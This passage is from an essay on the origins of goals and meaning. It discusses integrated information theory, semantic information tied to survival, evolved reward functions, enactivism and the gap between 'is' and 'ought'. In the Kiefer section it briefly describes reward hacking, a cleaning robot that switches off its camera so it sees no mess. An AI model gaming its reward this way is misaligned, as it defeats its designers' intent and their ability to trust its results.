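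She looks instead at how the parts of the brain constrain each other. For example, if an element switches on only when both its inputs are on, then its being on narrows the four possible combinations of inputs to one, regardless of who observes it. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, builds a measure called Φ from such constraints. Roughly, Φ is the information a system loses when it is cut in two in the way that loses the least.

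Two of the perfect animats are equally fit but differ in this respect. In one, signals run only from the sensors towards the motors. Some part of its brain is always unaffected by the rest, so Φ is 0, and Albantakis regards the brain as a cascade of switches with no boundary of its own. In the other, two hidden elements feed back to each other. They have a Φ above 0 and form what she calls a causally autonomous entity, which doesn't include the animat's sensors or motors.

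Albantakis thinks a goal can matter to a system only if the system is unified, which makes integration a requirement for having goals. But she writes that the animats, including the integrated one, are "still a long way" from having intrinsic goals. She suggests that people see intentions in both animats because it is useful to see the world that way.

The argument depends on integrated information theory, which many scientists reject. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. It is also hard to see how behaviour could test the distinction, since Albantakis accepts that a brain without feedback could in principle solve any task if it had enough elements and time. She reports that a harder task, which needed more memory, led to more integrated brains. This suggests that feedback is an efficient way to build a capable animat, but an efficient design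 needn't have goals. In both animats, the programmers supplied the rule about small and large blocks.

### Survival as the standard

Several researchers have tried to find a standard that no programmer supplies, and most of them have chosen survival. Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, starts with physical correlation. If two systems could be in N_A and N_B states separately but only N_AB combinations are possible, they have

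log₂(N_A · N_B) − log₂ N_AB

bits of information about each other. Each end of a compass needle can be a north or a south pole, but the ends always differ, so only two of the four combinations occur and each end has 1 bit of information about the other. Correlations of this kind are everywhere, so they can't amount to meaning by themselves.

Rovelli, a physicist, asks what would happen to a living thing if one erased the correlation between it and its surroundings and left everything else unchanged. Suppose food is equally likely to lie to the left or right of a bacterium. The bacterium swims the correct way 90% of the time and starves if it goes the wrong way, so its chance of starving is 0.1. Without the correlation between its movement and the food, the chance would be 0.5. Rovelli calls the difference, 0.4, the significance of the information.

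If food is plentiful on both sides, erasing the correlation does the bacterium no harm. Rovelli still counts the information as indirectly meaningful, because it could help the bacterium in another situation or help it acquire other information that is useful. He hopes to extend the account to newspapers and human language by adding steps of this kind. But the extension needs a limit on which other situations count, since almost any correlation could save a life in some situation.

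Rovelli took the idea of erasing correlations from Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who later published the full theory in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018). In that paper, they object to the common practice of assigning a system a goal, such as maximising utility, and then counting the information that helps it reach that goal. Information found this way has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, not for the system. They also decline to define the goal by evolutionary history, because that definition wouldn't apply to a synthetic organism or a protocell.

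Kolchinsky and Wolpert's procedure for measuring semantic information requires a measure of viability, or how well the system continues to exist. They compare the system's viability after some period with what it would have been if someone had scrambled its correlations with its environment at the start. The difference is the value of the information. Semantic information is the least information that would have kept viability just as high.

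A bird remembers which of eight trees contains its winter food, which is 3 bits of information if all eight are equally likely. The trees stand in four close pairs, and the bird finds the food if it flies to either tree of the correct pair. Scrambling its memory of which tree in the pair it used leaves 2 bits and does no harm, but scrambling any more makes starvation more likely, so 2 of the 3 bits are semantic information. If the bird can search only one pair before it starves, scrambling everything reduces its chance of survival from 1 to 1/4. The calculation resembles the one for relevant information, with viability in place of utility.

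Rocks and hurricanes don't depend on information to continue existing. Rocks swapped between fields would be no more likely to crumble within a year, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea under cool air would last about as long over the next hour. The value of information can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, the researcher must still choose the boundary between system and environment, the period, the starting probabilities, the measure of viability and the method of scrambling. If the period were a minute instead of a year, the bird's memory would have no value, because no bird starves in a minute. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary and period that maximize semantic information, which might even detect agents automatically.

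Their preferred measure of viability, low entropy, is also questionable. Low entropy means that the system stays within a narrow range of states. A living bird must do this, but a dead bird in a freezer does it too. As with the dark room, something other than the formula must specify the range in which the animal is alive.

### Whether information explains the goal

If a researcher replaced the chance of surviving with the chance of dying and left the rest of the theory unchanged, all the calculations would still work, and the mutant bacterium would now have the valuable information. The mathematics of information gives no reason to prefer either version. In these accounts, then, information explains how the organism serves a goal that comes from survival.

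Kolchinsky and Wolpert would reply that survival differs from the goals a scientist could assign, because they regard self-maintenance as an autonomous agent's intrinsic goal, independent of anyone's analysis. Ovalle and Lucas mention a similar suggestion, that viability, even if a researcher has to define it, captures something general about physical systems and is more objective than a reward for a particular task. This is a fair defence of starting from survival, but it relies on a claim about living things rather than on information theory.

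Darwin's theory offers a better reason for starting there. Rovelli explains that it reverses the apparent order of cause and purpose. A mechanism exists because organisms that had it stayed alive, and that is why it now looks as if it exists in order to keep them alive. Empedocles had a version of this idea, but Aristotle rejected it because animals are born with suitable parts instead of acquiring them at random. His objection could be answered only once inheritance was understood. Rovelli later concludes in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) that purpose, understood in this way, is compatible with a purely physical world.

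Not everyone accepts that adding selection to correlation produces meaning. *Does purely physical information have meaning?* (2020), a comment on Rovelli's paper, points out that Shannon defined a measure of information but not information itself. But selection is the important ingredient in the origin of goals, however that dispute is resolved.

### How selection can produce a reward

Selection favours whatever leaves descendants, but an animal acts on hunger, fear or curiosity. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, connect the two. They treat the reward as something that evolution can adjust, and define the best reward function as the one whose owner ends up fittest:

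R* = the reward function R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole life history of an agent that learns and acts to collect reward R, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average is over the environments the agent might live in. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) uses the same framework to clarify how intrinsic motivation differs from other kinds.

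The best reward need not be fitness itself. Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of the corridor, lives for four steps, looks one step ahead and leaves offspring only if it reaches food in cell 5. If eating is its only reward, it sees no difference between its actions until it reaches cell 4, so it has to go right three times by luck, which happens once in 27 lives. An agent rewarded for moving right reaches the food every time. Selection would therefore favour a reward for moving right, although fitness depends only on food. An agent that could plan four steps ahead would do equally well with either reward.

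A taste for information or control could arise in the same way, if it helped animals that couldn't foresee what would be useful. The quantities in the earlier sections would then be candidates for R, and whether selection favoured them would depend on the animal and its environment. Equal numbers of bits can differ greatly in their effect on fitness, so there is no reason to expect a drive for bits as such.

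The framework needs a fitness function, which somebody has to write in a simulation. Nobody has to write one in nature, where fitness only describes which organisms leave descendants, so the explanation can end there without appealing to another goal. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Re-biologizing RL*, think this is too early to stop. They consider evolution necessary but not sufficient for an account of agency, and turn to research on the origin of life. Selection can begin only once there are things that maintain and copy themselves, so their origin has to be explained first.

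### Norms from self-maintenance

Enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science, treats self-maintenance as central. Enactivists hold that perceiving is something an organism does, and that the world matters to an organism because it must keep itself going. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) apply this to machines in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* and find something missing in reward. This is notable because Richard Sutton is closely associated with the reward hypothesis.

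Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system can judge its own success and whether the standard of success is its own. A system that learns from examples labelled by people meets neither condition. A thermostat can register how far it is from its target, but someone else set the target. A reinforcement learner goes further because it can judge a whole course of action by its consequences, but its reward function still comes from outside. Rafiee and Sutton count Tishby and Polani's perception-action cycle, active inference and intrinsic motivation as progress because the standard depends more on the agent's own activity. They conclude that full autonomy has not been achieved, because none of these approaches derives the standard from the agent's need to maintain its own organisation.

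This diagnosis of the earlier accounts seems right. Under empowerment, an agent that could fall apart should act the same as one that couldn't, unless someone includes falling apart in the model. How to fix the problem is less clear. Rafiee and Sutton don't offer a working method, and they ask whether a machine's self-maintenance would concern its battery, hardware or learned skills.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has a battery that lasts ten moves and the charger is in cell 5. If a designer rewards a high battery reading, the standard again comes from outside. If nobody rewards it, the agent stops when the battery is empty. The danger of stopping doesn't make the agent go to the charger unless something connects that danger to its behaviour, such as selection among many agents or a learning rule that responds to low power. Evolution made that connection in organisms, and Ovalle and Lucas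 made it for the Flappy Bird agent through the signal and learning rule they chose.

Some goals work against self-maintenance. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. Natural selection easily explains this behavior, because the salmon reproduce before they die. An account based on each animal's need to preserve itself can explain it only by extending "self" beyond the individual animal.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, applies a related view to artificial intelligence. "Alignment" usually means giving an AI system values compatible with human ones, but Kiefer asks whether such a system can value anything at all. Kiefer again treats motivation as variety under constraints, and adds that this formula isn't enough. In a living thing, physical fluctuations drive behaviour, and constraints such as its body's structure channel them, much as stacked logs channel a fire.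 Any particular goal is a by-product of the organism continually producing itself. A digital computer, by contrast, has to suppress fluctuations in its transistors to run a program correctly. Kiefer concludes that a simulated agent has no motivation of its own, even if its program minimises free energy, and that real motivation requires hardware whose physical behaviour is the thinking.

Kiefer's evidence is that such a lack of motivation would predict "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward in a way the designer didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot that gets a reward when it sees no mess might switch off its camera. But people also take drugs that produce pleasure without the benefits that pleasure evolved to signal, and nobody concludes that they have no desires. Kiefer also concedes that defining agency as the capacity to originate change seems at first to include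 every physical system. Harnessing fluctuations does differ from suppressing them, but it takes a further argument to get from that difference to wanting something.

### Explaining a preference and justifying it

Even if one of these accounts succeeded completely, and a biologist could derive everything an animal wants from its body and ancestry, the account would explain the animal's preferences without showing that it ought to have them. For example, people like sugar because the taste helped their ancestors find energy, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should eat more of it. David Hume made the general point in 1740, when he complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

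Rovelli writes that meaningful information has value "only in the sense that it increases" the chances of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a bacterium swimming away from food as taking the wrong actions, and they too mean wrong for its viability.

The accounts can justify the means to a goal. If the agent in the corridor wants to reach cell 5, it should go right, and if processing information uses scarce resources, it should go right without looking. The accounts justify subgoals and useful sensors in the same way. But all of this depends on a final goal, and without one, an agent that only tries to process less information has no reason to do anything.

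Enactivists speak of norms and of success and failure, but this doesn't close the gap. They could say that an organism can't treat self-maintenance as optional, because it wouldn't exist without it, but that doesn't show that it ought to exist. A tumour cell also maintains itself, often better than its neighbours, and its success gives the patient no reason to leave it alone. The philosopher David Enoch made a similar objection in 2006 to attempts to derive norms from what it takes to be an agent. He argued that someone can always ask why they should be an agent in that sense.

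Kiefer finds openness to change central to living systems and suggests that it may be a sufficient kernel for moral agency, pointing to agreement among philosophical and religious traditions. Those traditions may well be right to value openness. But an agent that is open to change can change for the worse, so one needs a standard for telling better changes from worse ones, and variety doesn't provide it.

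The Convergent Science Network interviewer ended by asking Polani what law his followers should obey. He chose the golden rule rather than a law about maximising empowerment or saving bits. He said the rule needs generalising, because a machine that can store its memory elsewhere would see being switched off differently from a human. In his version, one should not do to others what, according to one's best model of them, they wouldn't want. Information theory could help with that model by estimating what another agent can perceive and do. But Polani took the premise that the other's wishes should count from the rule itself, which he described as much older than his own work.
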